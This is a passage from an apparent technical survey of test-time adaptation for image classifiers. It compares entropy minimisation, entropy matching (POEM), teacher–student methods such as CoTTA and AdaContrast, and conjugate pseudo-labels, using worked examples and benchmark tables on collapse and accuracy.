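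The experiments support making the branches asymmetric, despite the theorem's limits. Removing the stop-gradient lowered accuracy on the sorted images from 51.6% to 20.5% for the group-normalised network and from 64.1% to 38.5% for a vision transformer. The transformer reached 60.7% with a predictor with fixed random weights, compared with 47.3% for Tent, so making the branches differ was enough for most of the gain. In another run, the entropy levelled off above zero while accuracy kept rising.

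Across the five networks and four groups of corruptions, ZeroSiam averaged 50.1% accuracy on shuffled images and 52.9% on sorted ones, compared with 29.0% for the source model. It matched or beat the source model in all 20 combinations, in both orders. It also stayed at about 72% on fog after first adapting to pure random noise, while CETA, another entropy method, fell from 67.3% to 27.2%.

When Chen and colleagues adapted only on images that the source model had misclassified, ZeroSiam averaged 52.0%, and no earlier method exceeded 34%. They describe the improvement as consistent across all corruptions and networks, but in their detailed results the group-normalised network fell from 69.3% to 60.2% on brightness and from 52.3% to 45.4% on JPEG compression.

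Chen and colleagues ran Tent until a vision transformer collapsed, then switched to ZeroSiam with a randomly initialised predictor. The model recovered under four of the seven corruptions they tried. This is the most direct evidence that constant predictions are often unstable under ZeroSiam, though a model can remain stuck making them.

### Matching the source model's uncertainty

Entropy minimisation has no natural stopping point short of full certainty. *Protected Test-Time Adaptation via Online Entropy Matching* (Bar, Shaer and Romano, 2024) introduced POEM, which instead adapts the model until its entropies on test images are distributed like the source model's entropies on ordinary images.

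It needs a set of unlabelled images from the training distribution, which the strict rules of test-time adaptation exclude. From these, it computes F(H), the share of ordinary images with an entropy of H or less. For each test image, POEM then does the following:

1. It computes the prediction's entropy H and its rank u = F(H). A rank of 0.8 means that the model is less certain than it was on 80% of ordinary images.
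2. It adjusts the rank to Q(u) = ½εu² + (1 − ½ε)u, where ε lies between −2 and 2.
3. It converts the adjusted rank back into a target entropy, H* = F⁻¹(Q(u)).
4. It takes a gradient step on the loss ½(H − H*)².

POEM chooses ε through a betting game. It starts with one unit of imaginary money, bets on whether the next rank u will be above or below 0.5, and multiplies its money by 1 + ε(u − 0.5). It learns ε from past ranks to win as much as possible. Without a shift, the ranks would be spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the chance of ever reaching 20 times the starting money would be at most 1 in 20. A large fortune is therefore evidence of a shift, so the same calculation can warn an operator that the test data have changed.

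In fog, most ranks are above 0.5 and ε becomes positive. With ε = 1, a rank of 0.8 becomes 0.72, which gives the image a lower target entropy. If the model has become too certain, ε becomes negative. With ε = −1, a rank of 0.1 becomes 0.145, and the update makes the model less certain, which entropy minimisation is never meant to do. When nothing has changed, ε stays near zero and the model is barely updated.

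Bar and colleagues compare minimising entropy with matching entropies on two bell-shaped classes centred on +1 and −1. Even when the test data had not changed, minimising entropy moved the decision boundary until the model always predicted −1, while matching entropies left the boundary near zero. When they shifted both classes by 1, matching entropies moved the boundary far enough to restore the original accuracy.

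A constant, fully confident output does not match the source distribution, so it should no longer be a minimum, but in practice POEM's loss usually almost disappears there. If every entropy is zero, every rank is about zero, and Q(0) is zero for any ε. The target is then the lowest entropy on the ordinary images, which is usually close to zero too. POEM therefore resists moving toward collapse much more than it penalizes a model that has already collapsed.

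Entropy also doesn't depend on which class the model chose. If the dog's margin changed from −0.5 to +0.5, its entropy would be the same, and the four images would match the original distribution perfectly even though the model would label all of them "cat".

On ImageNet-C at severity 5, with images arriving one at a time, POEM reached 67.4% accuracy with a vision transformer, compared with 64.1% for EATA, 62.2% for Tent and 51.7% for the source model. With a group-normalised network, POEM's lead over EATA was much smaller, at 38.9% to 38.6%. The published version also drops high-entropy images and gives more weight to confident ones, so matching isn't its only safeguard. Bar and colleagues report that POEM adapts fastest on short streams and performs comparably to strong baselines on longer ones, but their longer CIFAR stream had only 112,500 images.

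### Uncertainty mass, ranking and feature terms

COME, which Zhang and colleagues proposed in 2024, lets the model keep some of its probability for "don't know". From logits z it computes

b_c = exp(z_c) / S and u = K / S, where S = Σ_k exp(z_k) + K,

and minimises the entropy of the K + 1 numbers b_1, …, b_K and u. Logits of 2.2 and 0, which softmax turns into 0.9 and 0.1, become 0.75 and 0.08, with 0.17 left for "don't know". COME also blocks the gradient from changing the overall size of the logits, so the model can't lower the loss simply by making them larger.

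The loss still treats each image separately, so it adds no penalty for giving them all the same confident answer. Chen and colleagues combined COME with DeYO's filters and measured 0.3% accuracy on a small vision transformer under noise, compared with 1.8% for the source model. COME barely changed accuracy on the group-normalised network.

Ranked entropy minimisation, by Han, Na and Hwang (2025), hides parts of each image and assumes that the model should be less certain when more of the image is hidden. One part of its loss trains predictions on heavily masked images to agree with those on lightly masked ones. Another part, of the general form max(0, H_less − H_more + margin), applies a penalty unless the entropy for the more masked image, H_more, exceeds the entropy for the less masked image, H_less, by at least the margin.

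If a model predicts the same class with complete certainty for every image, its entropy is zero at every level of masking, so the ranking loss is also zero unless its margin is positive. Processing the masked copies also takes more time and memory. On a vision transformer, Chen and colleagues measured 346 seconds and 27 gigabytes for ranked entropy minimisation, against 113 seconds and 8 gigabytes for Tent. When adapting only on misclassified images, ranked entropy minimisation scored 56.9%, compared with 30.7% for Tent and 64.5% for ZeroSiam.

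*Adapt in the Wild* extends SAR to SAR², which has two penalties on features, both using a stored average feature vector, or centroid, for each class. The redundancy term discourages different feature dimensions from carrying the same information. The inequity term is −H(softmax(g(c̄))), where c̄ is the average of the class centroids and g is the classifier. If all features move into the geyser region, the classifier confidently labels their average a geyser, and this term reaches its highest value. If the term has enough weight, a constant answer no longer minimises the total loss.

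Averaging by class also makes the term less sensitive to class frequencies. In the four-image example, the cat centroid has a margin of 1.17 and the dog centroid −0.5. Their average is 0.33, or 58% "cat", whereas the diversity term uses an average of 65%. *Adapt in the Wild* also objects to the diversity term because a model can raise the entropy of its average prediction by making individual predictions less certain, which works against the entropy loss. According to the paper, the inequity term avoids this and improves both accuracy and confidence calibration.

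The term "neural collapse" refers to a regular arrangement of features that appears late in ordinary, successful training, not to a model giving one answer for everything. The features of each class gather tightly around their average, the class averages spread as far apart as possible, and the classifier's weight vector for each class lines up with that class's average. The network then predicts the class whose average is nearest, and it can classify its training images perfectly.

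Chen, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Neural Collapse in Test-Time Adaptation*, found that corruption disturbs this arrangement. The features of misclassified images drift away from the weight vector of the true class and towards that of a wrong one, and the drift grows with severity. Their method, NCTTA, pulls features back towards the weight vectors of plausible classes. To choose these, it mixes the model's probabilities with a score for how close the features are to each weight vector, then takes the k highest classes as the target set T. The alignment loss is

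L = −log [ (1/k) Σ_{c in T} exp(cos(f, w_c)) / Σ_c exp(cos(f, w_c)) ],

where f is the image's feature vector, w_c is the weight vector of class c, and cos is their cosine similarity. NCTTA adds this to the entropy loss, drops uncertain images and weights the rest.

With k = 1, the alignment term does not exclude collapse, because a model whose features all point along the weight vector for the geyser class would minimize both losses. In practice, the term still raised NCTTA's average accuracy on severity-5 ImageNet-C with a vision transformer to 66.5%, from 53.2% with the same filter and weights alone. Under snow, NCTTA reached 68.7%, while the source model scored 22.2% and Tent 17.3%.

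### What the balanced-class assumption costs

The diversity term is the only one of these designs whose minimum depends directly on how evenly the model spreads its answers. This dependence clearly rules out the constant answer, but it can also do harm. In the four-image example, the term keeps lowering the bias past a seemingly useful first step of −0.020 until it reaches −0.75. The margins are then 1.25, 0.25, −0.25 and −1.25, so the model labels two images as cats and two as dogs. One of those labeled as dogs is really a cat, so accuracy has fallen to 75%, the same as after the collapse that the term prevented.

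The drop in accuracy is larger when classes are very uneven. In the most imbalanced mammogram collection, the common class makes up about 84% of the images. A model that reached the minimum of the diversity loss would predict each class half the time, so it would misclassify at least 34% of the images. Penalising the distance from the true class frequencies, rather than from an even split, avoids these forced errors, but in most uses the frequencies in the new data are as unknown as the labels.

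A stream can also be balanced overall but uneven at any moment, as when images arrive sorted by class. A batch of 64 cat images should get 64 identical predictions, but a diversity term computed on that batch pushes them apart. Averaging over many batches helps only if the average covers more images than the longest run of one class. DSBR depends on the same estimate. On a group-normalised network with images sorted by class, Nielen and colleagues measured 38.2% with α = 0.9 and 46.8% with α = 0.99. However, a slower average takes longer to reflect a new bias.

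POEM assumes that the classes appear in the same proportions as in the source data, though not that they are equally common. If the test stream contains more images of an easy class, entropies fall even though the images themselves have not changed. Bar and colleagues acknowledge that their method might treat this as a shift and adapt unnecessarily.

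## Pseudo-labels from a teacher model

Teacher–student methods take their targets from a separate teacher model, whereas the methods described so far mostly take them from the model being updated. The teacher's weights either move slowly toward the student's or stay fixed.

### Entropy minimisation as training on one's own labels

For an image with logits z, probabilities p and label y, the cross-entropy loss −Σ y_c log p_c has the gradient

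∂L/∂z_k = p_k − y_k.

If the label is the model's own prediction, y = p, and gradient descent treats it as a constant, the gradient is zero for every class and the model does not change. Entropy minimisation uses the same loss and label but also lets the gradient flow through the label, which produces the whole entropy gradient derived earlier, −p_k(log p_k + H). For fixed predictions, the loss is lowest when the label puts all its weight on the most probable class, so each step moves the label, and with it the prediction, towards that class.

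Rusak, Schneider and colleagues (2021), in *If your data distribution shifts, use self-learning*, treat entropy minimisation as a teacher–student method whose teacher copies the student instantly. In their hard-label and soft-label versions, the teacher copies the student once per pass through the data. Soft labels from this teacher worked worse than hard labels or entropy minimisation, as might be expected, since soft labels give zero gradient when the teacher and student are identical.

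In 2022, Goyal and colleagues also linked pseudo-labels to entropy minimization, but by a different route, using a rule that derives a pseudo-label from the training loss. Cross-entropy can be written as f(z) − Σ y_k z_k, where f(z) = log Σ exp(z_k). The rule uses the gradient of f, which is the softmax output p, as the label. Replacing y with p gives f(z) − Σ p_k z_k, which equals the entropy. The rule therefore leads to Tent's loss for a classifier trained with cross-entropy, while other training losses lead to other labels.

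Wang and Wibisono (2022), in *Towards Understanding GD with Hard and Conjugate Pseudo-labels for Test-Time Adaptation*, proved that the choice of label can change the result of adaptation. They studied a linear classifier on two classes whose features follow bell-shaped distributions centered on opposite sides of zero. With a squared-error loss and hard labels of +1 and −1, the updates stop once every output reaches its label, even if the classifier still gives weight to irrelevant features. With Goyal's labels, the useful weight keeps growing until the irrelevant weights have little effect. With the logistic loss, the two-class form of cross-entropy, both kinds of label lead to the best classifier. The model has no bias term and its classes are equally common, so the analysis doesn't cover how either label behaves when one class starts to take over.

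### Hard labels and confidence thresholds

In the four-image example, hard labels move the shared bias by 0.097 in the first step, almost the same as the 0.102 from entropy. But as the dog's margin approaches zero, its push against this shift fades under entropy and grows under hard labels, from 0.38 to 0.5. With hard labels, the model therefore misclassifies the dog after the fourteenth step instead of the fifth.

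When the dog's margin changes sign, its label changes from "dog" to "cat" and its full push on the bias reverses. The next step moves the bias by 0.257, about 30 times as far as the previous step. In this example, hard labels delay the failure but make it more sudden.

Wang, Fink and colleagues saw the same delay when they trained γ and β on hard labels through the 15 corruptions of CIFAR-100-C. Average accuracy was 53.8%, compared with 39.1% for Tent, and accuracy on the last corruption was 35.5%, compared with 9.6% for Tent. Using test-batch statistics alone still did better than training on hard labels.

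The usual protection is a confidence threshold, which drops an image if the probability of its predicted class is too low. Rusak and colleagues tested thresholds of 0.5 and 0.9 on four corruption types reserved for choosing settings. They measured performance on ImageNet-C by mean corruption error, which divides a network's error by that of AlexNet, an older network, before averaging over corruptions. Lower scores are better, and they do not convert to accuracy.

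| Labels | No threshold | Threshold 0.5 | Threshold 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard labels, cross-entropy | 53.8 | 51.9 | 52.4 |
| Hard labels, noise-tolerant loss | 49.7 | 49.9 | 51.8 |

The unadapted network scored 69.5, and soft labels scored 60.1. A moderate threshold helped ordinary hard labels a little, but a strict one helped less, probably because it discards so many images.

### Robust pseudo-labelling

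The noise-tolerant loss in the table comes from research on training with mislabelled data. For an image whose pseudo-label is class i, it is

L = (1 − p_i^q) / q,

where q lies between 0 and 1. As q approaches 0 it becomes the cross-entropy −log p_i, and at q = 1 it is simply 1 − p_i. Rusak and colleagues call training on hard labels with this loss robust pseudo-labelling.

Cross-entropy raises the logit of the labelled class with a gradient of size 1 − p_i, where p_i is the model's probability for that class, so doubtful labels have the largest gradients. The noise-tolerant loss multiplies this gradient by p_i^q. With q = 0.8, a label with a probability of 0.9 keeps 92% of its gradient, one with 0.3 keeps 38%, and one with 0.05 keeps 9%. The factor works as a gradual threshold, which would explain why adding a hard threshold brought no further gain.

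With two classes, the predicted class always has a probability of at least 0.5, so the factor stays above 0.57 and changes little. With 1,000 classes, the leading class may have a probability of only a few per cent, so the factor can be much smaller. This may partly explain why robust pseudo-labelling did better than entropy minimisation on ImageNet-sized data and slightly worse on small data. On ImageNet-R, it raised a 50-layer network's accuracy from 36.2% to 45.9%, while entropy minimisation raised it to 43.9%. On CIFAR-10-C, another network's accuracy rose from 73.5% to 86.3% with robust pseudo-labelling and to 86.7% with entropy minimisation.

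Like entropy, this loss is zero when the model gives every image the same answer with full certainty, so it does not rule out collapse. Rusak and colleagues found that both methods broke down after enough passes through the data. To deal with this, they chose the learning rate and the number of passes using the four held-out corruptions.

Tolerance for some wrong labels does not help when nearly all of them are wrong. When Rusak and colleagues adapted a very large network to infographics, its accuracy fell from 22.1% to 5.7%. They also found that an unadapted 50-layer network often labelled infographics "website", sketches "envelope" and clip art "comic book". These labels are sensible descriptions of the style of picture, but they are wrong, and self-training reinforces this kind of shared error.

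### CoTTA: averaging the weights and the predictions

CoTTA, the 2022 method of Wang, Fink and colleagues, tries to make the labels themselves more accurate. Both copies start as the source model. For each batch, CoTTA does the following:

1. It runs the images through the unchanged source model and notes how confident the predictions are.
2. If the confidence is at or above a threshold, the teacher's ordinary predictions become the labels. If it is below, the teacher predicts 32 randomly altered copies of each image, and the average of those predictions becomes the label. The alterations include changes of colour, small shifts and rotations, blur, noise and mirror images.
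3. It takes one gradient step on the student to reduce the cross-entropy −Σ y'_c log p_c, where y' is the teacher's soft label and p the student's prediction.
4. It updates the teacher's weights with an exponential moving average, θ'_new = β θ'_old + (1 − β) θ_student, usually with β = 0.999.

The method outputs the teacher's predictions. It trains all the student's weights, and CoTTA also restores a few randomly chosen ones to their source values after each step.

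Averaging weights over many steps cancels some of the random error in individual updates, and averaging predictions over altered copies of an image reduces errors specific to any one copy. Wang, Fink and colleagues found that averaging over altered copies could lower accuracy on images that were already easy. They therefore used it only when the source model's confidence was low, which is a rough sign that the images are unusual.

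They added the parts one by one on the continual CIFAR-10-C sequence, at severity 5.

| Method | Gaussian noise (1st) | JPEG compression (15th) | Average of all 15 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test-batch statistics | 71.9% | 72.7% | 79.6% |
| Tent | 75.2% | 75.1% | 79.3% |
| EMA teacher | 72.8% | 80.1% | 81.7% |
| EMA teacher, averaged predictions | 75.5% | 81.3% | 82.6% |
| Full CoTTA, with restoration | 75.7% | 82.7% | 83.8% |

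The teacher-only method trailed Tent on the first corruption, as expected from a slowly changing average, but led it by five points on the last. This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of weight averaging, because Tent also trains far fewer weights.

CoTTA's results were strong for 2022. On CIFAR-100-C, its lead over test-batch statistics grew from 2.0 percentage points on the first corruption to 7.7 on the last, and on ImageNet-C it averaged 37.0% accuracy, against 33.5% for Tent. But the test streams were short, and later tests on longer streams did not support the natural conclusion that a slowly changing teacher keeps errors from building up.

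### AdaContrast: comparing images with each other

*Contrastive Test-Time Adaptation* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2022) proposed AdaContrast, which also learns from relations between images. It first improves each label by a vote among similar images. It lightly alters the image, finds the stored images with the most similar features, averages their predicted probabilities, and takes the most probable class as a hard label. If the model narrowly misclassifies a cat as a dog but confidently classifies most of the image's neighbours as cats, the vote corrects the label. The stored features and probabilities come from a copy of the model whose weights are a slow moving average of the model's own, which keeps them consistent from batch to batch.

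AdaContrast then alters the image more heavily, twice. The student turns one version into a feature vector q, and the averaged copy turns the other into k₊. The contrastive loss is

L = −log [ exp(q·k₊/τ) / Σ_{j in N} exp(q·k_j/τ) ],

where τ sets how sharply the loss reacts to differences in similarity. The set N contains k₊ and stored features of other images, known as negatives. The loss is low when q is much closer to the other version of its own image than to any negative. Take τ = 0.1, a similarity of 0.9 to k₊ and a single negative. If the similarity to the negative is 0.5, the loss is 0.02. If the negative moves closer, to 0.85, the loss rises to 0.47. This works directly against the merging of features that precedes many collapses.

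AdaContrast leaves images with the same pseudo-label out of the negatives N, so that it doesn't push the features of two cat images apart. This improved accuracy by 2.1 points on VisDA-C, but it means the contrastive loss doesn't protect against complete collapse. If every image is labelled "cat", N is empty and the contrastive loss is zero whatever the features are. The total loss also includes the cross-entropy on the voted labels and a diversity term like SHOT's, which still penalises complete collapse unless the predictions are fully certain.

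An experiment with a learning rate ten times too high shows how much the contrastive loss contributes to average per-class accuracy on VisDA-C after 15 passes through the images.

| Method | Normal learning rate | Ten times higher |
|---|---|---|
| Source model | 43.8% | 43.8% |
| Labels recomputed once per pass | 55.0% | 44.5% |
| Voted labels, recomputed for every batch | 86.5% | 9.9% |
| Voted labels and contrastive loss | 85.7% | 84.3% |
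| Full AdaContrast | 86.8% | 86.6% |

Voted labels gave nearly the best result at the normal learning rate but fell close to chance (8.3% for 12 classes) at the higher one. The training loss did not reveal this failure, because the model was fitting its own wrong labels well. At the normal rate, the contrastive loss did not improve the result on this test, so it served there only as a safeguard against collapse. AdaContrast scored 78.7% in the online protocol, which allows a single pass over the data.

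### What a running average keeps of the source model

According to Sójka and colleagues, the recent survey by Maharana and colleagues suggests that a teacher–student design inherently prevents collapse. The averaging formula gives reason for doubt. Writing it out over n steps gives

θ'_n = β^n θ0 + (1 − β) Σ_{i=1}^{n} β^(n−i) θ_i,

where θ_i are the student's weights after step i. The source weights' share of the average is β^n. With β = 0.999, it is 0.37 after 1,000 steps and 0.00005 after 10,000.

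The common ImageNet-C sequence has 75,000 images, or about 1,170 steps with batches of 64, so the source weights still have a share of 0.31 in the teacher's average when it ends. Repeating the sequence 20 times takes about 23,000 steps, and CCC takes about 117,000. On streams this long, the teacher is in effect an average of recent students, mostly from the last few thousand steps. The source weights' share measures how strongly the average pulls the teacher back if the student has gone wrong, and on long streams that pull is gone. It does not measure how much the model remembers, since a student that has barely moved would leave the teacher close to θ0 anyway.

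Sójka and colleagues describe each student update as a useful step plus an error caused by wrong labels. The average passes these errors on to the teacher, whose labels get worse, so the next update contains more error. The feedback is the same as in entropy minimisation, but delayed by about 1,000 steps.

A larger β lengthens the delay but also slows the teacher's adaptation. *Source-Free Controlled Adaptation of Teachers for Continual Test-Time Adaptation* (2026) describes a trade-off in which a low value lets the teacher adjust quickly to new conditions but also absorb the student's mistakes, so high values help when noise makes the labels unreliable. According to the paper, an averaged teacher reduces error accumulation only to some extent, and the paper's method adds a reset in case the teacher itself fails.

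Averaging weights also does not directly control which classes the labels favour. In *Controlling Temporal Pseudo-Label Marginals for Stable Online Test-Time Adaptation*, Amar and Lindenbaum (2026) tested a vision transformer with an EMA teacher on uneven ImageNet-C streams. In these streams, 50 of the 1,000 classes supplied about 84% of the images, and the favoured classes changed with each corruption. At the fastest of three adaptation speeds, two of three runs collapsed and average accuracy was 13.2%. In a similar stream where the unevenness also varied, the teacher's labels quickly narrowed to fewer classes as the model failed.

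Their remedy, SCALAR, stores the teacher's predictions for recent images (1,024 on ImageNet-C). It rescales the probabilities, alternating between classes and images, until each class has roughly its intended share of the total and each image's probabilities sum to 1. The student then trains partly on these balanced labels. With equal class shares as the target, accuracy at the fastest speed rose to 51.9%, and all runs remained stable. At the slowest speed, where the plain method was already stable, SCALAR lowered accuracy from 52.5% to 50.9%.

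That small loss reflects the assumption of balanced classes, which underlies both the equal target and the diversity term. Amar and Lindenbaum present the equal target as a way to stabilise the labels, not as an estimate of the true class frequencies.

### Freezing the teacher

Sójka and colleagues tried the simplest alternative, setting β to 1 so that the teacher's weights never change. They first isolated two losses by removing everything else from the methods. These were CoTTA's consistency loss, which is the cross-entropy between teacher and student, and AdaContrast's contrastive loss. In both cases the student made the final predictions, and the teacher and student both recomputed their normalisation statistics for each batch.

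| Loss | Teacher | ImageNet-C, once | ImageNet-C, 20 times | CCC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (source model) | – | 18.0% | 18.0% | 16.8% |
| Consistency | EMA | 27.3% | 7.9% | 1.6% |
| Consistency | Frozen | 28.8% | 31.3% | 27.2% |
| Contrastive | EMA | 35.5% | 22.1% | 5.8% |
| Contrastive | Frozen | 35.4% | 36.9% | 31.8% |

The choice of teacher made little difference on a single pass. With the EMA teacher, accuracy began to fall after the second repetition with the consistency loss and after the third with the contrastive loss.

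Test-batch statistics without any training did about as well as the frozen teacher with the consistency loss, at 31.4% on the repeated sequence and 27.3% on CCC. Freezing the teacher prevented the damage, but the consistency loss seems to have added nothing. The contrastive loss with a frozen teacher improved on test-batch statistics alone by 5.5 points on the repeated sequence and 4.5 on CCC.

The teacher's weights can stay frozen as long as its statistics keep updating. When Sójka and colleagues also fixed the teacher's statistics in the full CoTTA method, accuracy on the repeated ImageNet-C sequence fell from 35.4% to 17.6%, slightly below the source model's.

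### How a student can surpass a fixed teacher

The student can improve because it and the teacher process different versions of an image. If they had the same weights and received the same input, the student's soft-label gradient would be zero. Suppose the teacher predicts "cat" for the original image and the student predicts "dog" for a blurred copy. Training the student to answer "cat" makes its features less sensitive to blur, which can help on other images, including some that the teacher gets wrong.

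The teacher's mistakes also stay the same size. The student fits one set of shared weights to the labels of many images, so mistakes that push the weights in different directions partly cancel. Sójka and colleagues say the method is stable because the errors do not compound. In the four-image example, hard labels from a frozen teacher would move the bias to 0.54 and no further, because the dog's label would stay "dog". This bias is just enough to misclassify the dog, but labels from the model itself would let the bias grow without limit.

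The contrastive loss limits the student even less, because the frozen teacher supplies features to compare rather than class labels, so the teacher's accuracy does not cap the student's. In the isolated experiments, the student ended up about as accurate as its frozen teacher under the consistency loss and clearly more accurate under the contrastive loss. In the full methods, students were more accurate than their frozen teachers in nearly every combination of method and benchmark. The two exceptions, AdaContrast on ImageNet-R and CoTTA on CIFAR-10-C, disappeared when Sójka and colleagues chose the learning rate using the true labels, which are not available in deployment. With an EMA teacher, the student and teacher stayed close to each other, whether they were improving or failing.

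### Negative flips

Sójka and colleagues measured accumulated damage by the negative flip rate, the share of all images that the source model classifies correctly but the adapted model gets wrong. Averaged over four teacher–student methods, this rate stayed level throughout the long runs when the teacher was frozen, but rose in most experiments with EMA teachers.

The negative flip rate can rise while accuracy is still high. On ImageNet-C repeated 20 times, the full CoTTA method with its EMA teacher averaged 52.8% accuracy, the best of all the methods tested, even though its negative flips increased with every repetition. The source model classified only 18.0% of the images correctly, so negative flips could lower accuracy by at most 18.0 points, while CoTTA must have corrected the source model's errors on at least 34.8% of all images. Sójka and colleagues take the rising rate as a sign that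 CoTTA would eventually fall below the source model on a long enough stream. That is plausible, but the run was too short to show it.

A separate measurement tracked the effective rank of the features of 150 images during adaptation, which is roughly the number of independent directions the features use. With batches of 64, a method did worse than the source model in six cases, and in four of them the effective rank also halved. Freezing the teacher kept the rank high, which is consistent with the view that collapse is a merging of features.

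### The cost of a fixed teacher

Freezing the teacher lowered CoTTA's accuracy on that ImageNet-C run from 52.8% to 35.4%. That is still about double the source model's accuracy, but only four points above using test-batch statistics alone. Sójka and colleagues explain that a fixed teacher keeps the student too close to the source model, so the student can't make large changes even when they would help.

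They also ran both full methods with several values of β on sequences repeated 20 times.

| Benchmark and method | β = 0.99 | β = 0.999 | β = 0.9999 | Frozen (β = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10-C, AdaContrast | 79.3% | 81.9% | 85.8% | 85.4% |
| CIFAR-10-C, CoTTA | 14.9% | 55.9% | 78.3% | 68.4% |
| ImageNet-C, AdaContrast | 5.4% | 18.8% | 38.6% | 40.4% |
| ImageNet-C, CoTTA | 23.6% | 52.8% | 50.9% | 35.4% |

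At β = 0.9999, the averaged teacher beat the frozen one in three of the four rows. But the source weights' share of the teacher still falls to 0.37 after 10,000 steps and 0.00005 after 100,000, so the same decline should come about ten times later. When Sójka and colleagues extended a test to 100 repetitions, CoTTA with β = 0.9999 fell below the frozen version. The best β therefore depends on the length of the stream, which an operator may not know in advance.

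Rusak and colleagues had found that fresher labels worked better on short runs, with the number of passes chosen to stop in time. With robust pseudo-labelling, the mean corruption error was 54.0 when the teacher never changed, 49.7 when it copied the student after every pass, and 49.2 when it copied the student after every step.

A compromise is to let the teacher learn for a while and then freeze it. Sójka and colleagues froze CoTTA's teacher after the first of the 20 passes and got 45.0% on ImageNet-C, which falls between the results for a teacher frozen from the start and one that keeps learning. On DomainNet-126, however, the same schedule got 49.1%, lower than both a teacher frozen from the start (56.0%) and the source model (54.7%). One pass was evidently too long there, and there is no way to tell from the unlabelled stream when to stop.

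These experiments ran CoTTA with one altered copy of each image instead of 32, to save time. In checks with all 32, the results on ImageNet-C and ImageNet-R were much the same. On CIFAR-10-C, using 32 copies raised accuracy, but CoTTA was still less accurate than the source model.

A frozen teacher also keeps the source model's flaws, such as the bias towards "geyser" in the fog test. When Sójka and colleagues added random noise to the source weights to imitate worse starting models, accuracy generally fell too, but the frozen versions were no more sensitive to source quality than the originals, and sometimes less.

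## Objectives and starting weights learned in advance

Researchers designed entropy, diversity and teacher–student losses by hand, then tested whether minimising them raised accuracy. Meta-learning makes that test part of training, while labelled images are still available. It simulates adaptation, compares the adapted model's predictions with the labels, and adjusts the loss or the starting weights so that adaptation works better.

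### Two nested loops

The inner loop imitates what happens during use. It takes some images x without their labels and makes one gradient step on an unsupervised loss ℓ_φ, where φ stands for any adjustable parameters of the loss itself:

θ' = θ − α ∇ℓ_φ(θ; x).

The outer loop measures the updated model's supervised loss L on labelled images (x', y') and takes a gradient step to reduce it. Written as one problem, this is

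min over θ and φ of Σ L(θ − α ∇ℓ_φ(θ; x); x', y'),

where the sum runs over simulated tasks, such as images from different hospitals or with different kinds of noise. Researchers call this a bilevel problem because it depends on the result of another optimisation. A method that changes only φ learns a loss, and one that changes only θ learns starting weights.

If the inner step is small and both loops use similar images, then

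L(θ') ≈ L(θ) − α ∇L(θ) · ∇ℓ_φ(θ).

The dot product is positive when the two gradients point in broadly the same direction, so the outer loop favours a loss, or starting weights, for which the unsupervised gradient is aligned with the labelled one.

The number of steps the outer loop simulates can change whether it rewards or penalises a procedure. In the four-image example, suppose the original answers (three cats and one dog) are right. The average cross-entropy on the true labels starts at 0.347, and one entropy step on the shared bias lowers it to 0.338. An outer loop that simulates one step would reward this procedure, although the step moves the model towards answering "cat" for everything. After nine steps the loss is 0.363, so an outer loop that simulates nine steps would penalise the same procedure.

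### A small network as the loss

In *Test-Time Adaptation via Conjugate Pseudo-labels*, Goyal, Sun and colleagues (2022) used nested loops to find out what a good adaptation loss looks like. They replaced the loss with a small network that takes one image's logits and outputs a single number for the inner loop to minimise. The outer loop used labelled images from four corruptions that CIFAR-10-C sets aside for validation. They then adapted the classifier, a 26-layer network trained on CIFAR-10, to the usual 15 corruptions.

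The learned loss gave 87.65% accuracy, compared with 86.86% for Tent's entropy. When they varied one logit and plotted the learned loss, the curve closely matched a rescaled entropy,

s · H(softmax(z/T)),

where s sets the size of the loss and T is a temperature. Dividing the logits by a temperature above 1 makes predictions less certain. With T = 2, logits of 2.2 and 0 give probabilities of 0.75 and 0.25 instead of 0.9 and 0.1. Adapting with the fitted formula gave 87.68%, so the formula captured whatever was useful in the network.

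The same shape appeared with other architectures, datasets, noise types and outer losses. Only training the classifier itself with squared error instead of cross-entropy changed it. The learned loss was then close to a negative quadratic and reached 86.52%, against 85.43% for entropy.

Goyal and colleagues treat the learned loss as an experiment rather than a proposed method, since it requires labels for corrupted images. The experiment cannot show that entropy is the best loss overall. The loss network processed one image at a time, so it could not represent a diversity term or any other loss that compares predictions across images. Each outer update also accounted for only one inner step, which is too short to reveal a slow collapse.

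Tuning the temperature removed the advantage of robust pseudo-labelling, the newer loss, over entropy minimisation on CIFAR-100-C. Without a temperature, entropy minimisation scored 58.9% and robust pseudo-labelling 60.2%. With a tuned temperature, they scored 63.9% and 63.6%. Goyal and colleagues suggest that a temperature may restrain the updates by making predictions less confident. In the four-image example, T = 2 cuts the first step from 0.102 to 0.039, but the step still goes towards "cat". Goyal and colleagues tuned T on the labelled validation corruptions, and an operator without such labels has to guess it.

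### Conjugate pseudo-labels

The method that Goyal and colleagues do propose involves no meta-learning. It derives the adaptation loss from the loss used to train the classifier, in three steps:

1. Write the training loss for an image with logits z and label y as f(z) − Σ y_k z_k. Cross-entropy and squared error both have this form, apart from terms that do not depend on z.
2. Assume that the network is large enough to fit almost every training image. Training then brings z close to the minimum of this expression, where the gradient is zero and so ∇f(z) = y.
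3. Since ∇f(z) is close to the label at that point, put it in the label's place. The result, f(z) − Σ (∇f(z))_k z_k, requires no label.

The minimum in step 2, as a function of y, is −f*(y), where f* is the convex conjugate of f. Goyal and colleagues therefore call ∇f(z) the conjugate pseudo-label.

For cross-entropy, f(z) is log Σ exp(z_k), the pseudo-label is the softmax output p, and the loss is the entropy of p. With logits of 2.2 and 0, for example, f is 2.305 and Σ p_k z_k is 1.980, so the loss is 0.325, the entropy of a 0.9/0.1 prediction. For squared error, f(z) is ½‖z‖², the pseudo-label is z itself, and the loss is −½‖z‖², the negative quadratic shape from the learned-loss experiment.

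The derivation does not involve shifted images. Goyal and colleagues assume that the source weights are still reasonably close to the best weights for the new data. In heavy fog, the source model classified a quarter of the images as geysers, so the pseudo-labels for many images would repeat that mistake.

The method differs from Tent only for classifiers trained with a loss other than cross-entropy. One such loss is PolyLoss, which adds ε(1 − p_y) to the cross-entropy, where p_y is the probability of the true class. Its conjugate pseudo-label is softer than the model's prediction. With ε = 6, for example, a prediction of 0.9/0.1 becomes a label of 0.69/0.31. The table compares the two adaptation losses on classifiers trained with PolyLoss, after one pass through each test set. The ImageNet-C figures are averages over the five severities.

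| Test | Source model | Entropy | Conjugate pseudo-labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100-C | 36.1% | 61.8% | 63.2% |
| ImageNet-C | 37.8% | 54.5% | 56.0% |
| ImageNet-R | 35.8% | 41.8% | 44.4% |
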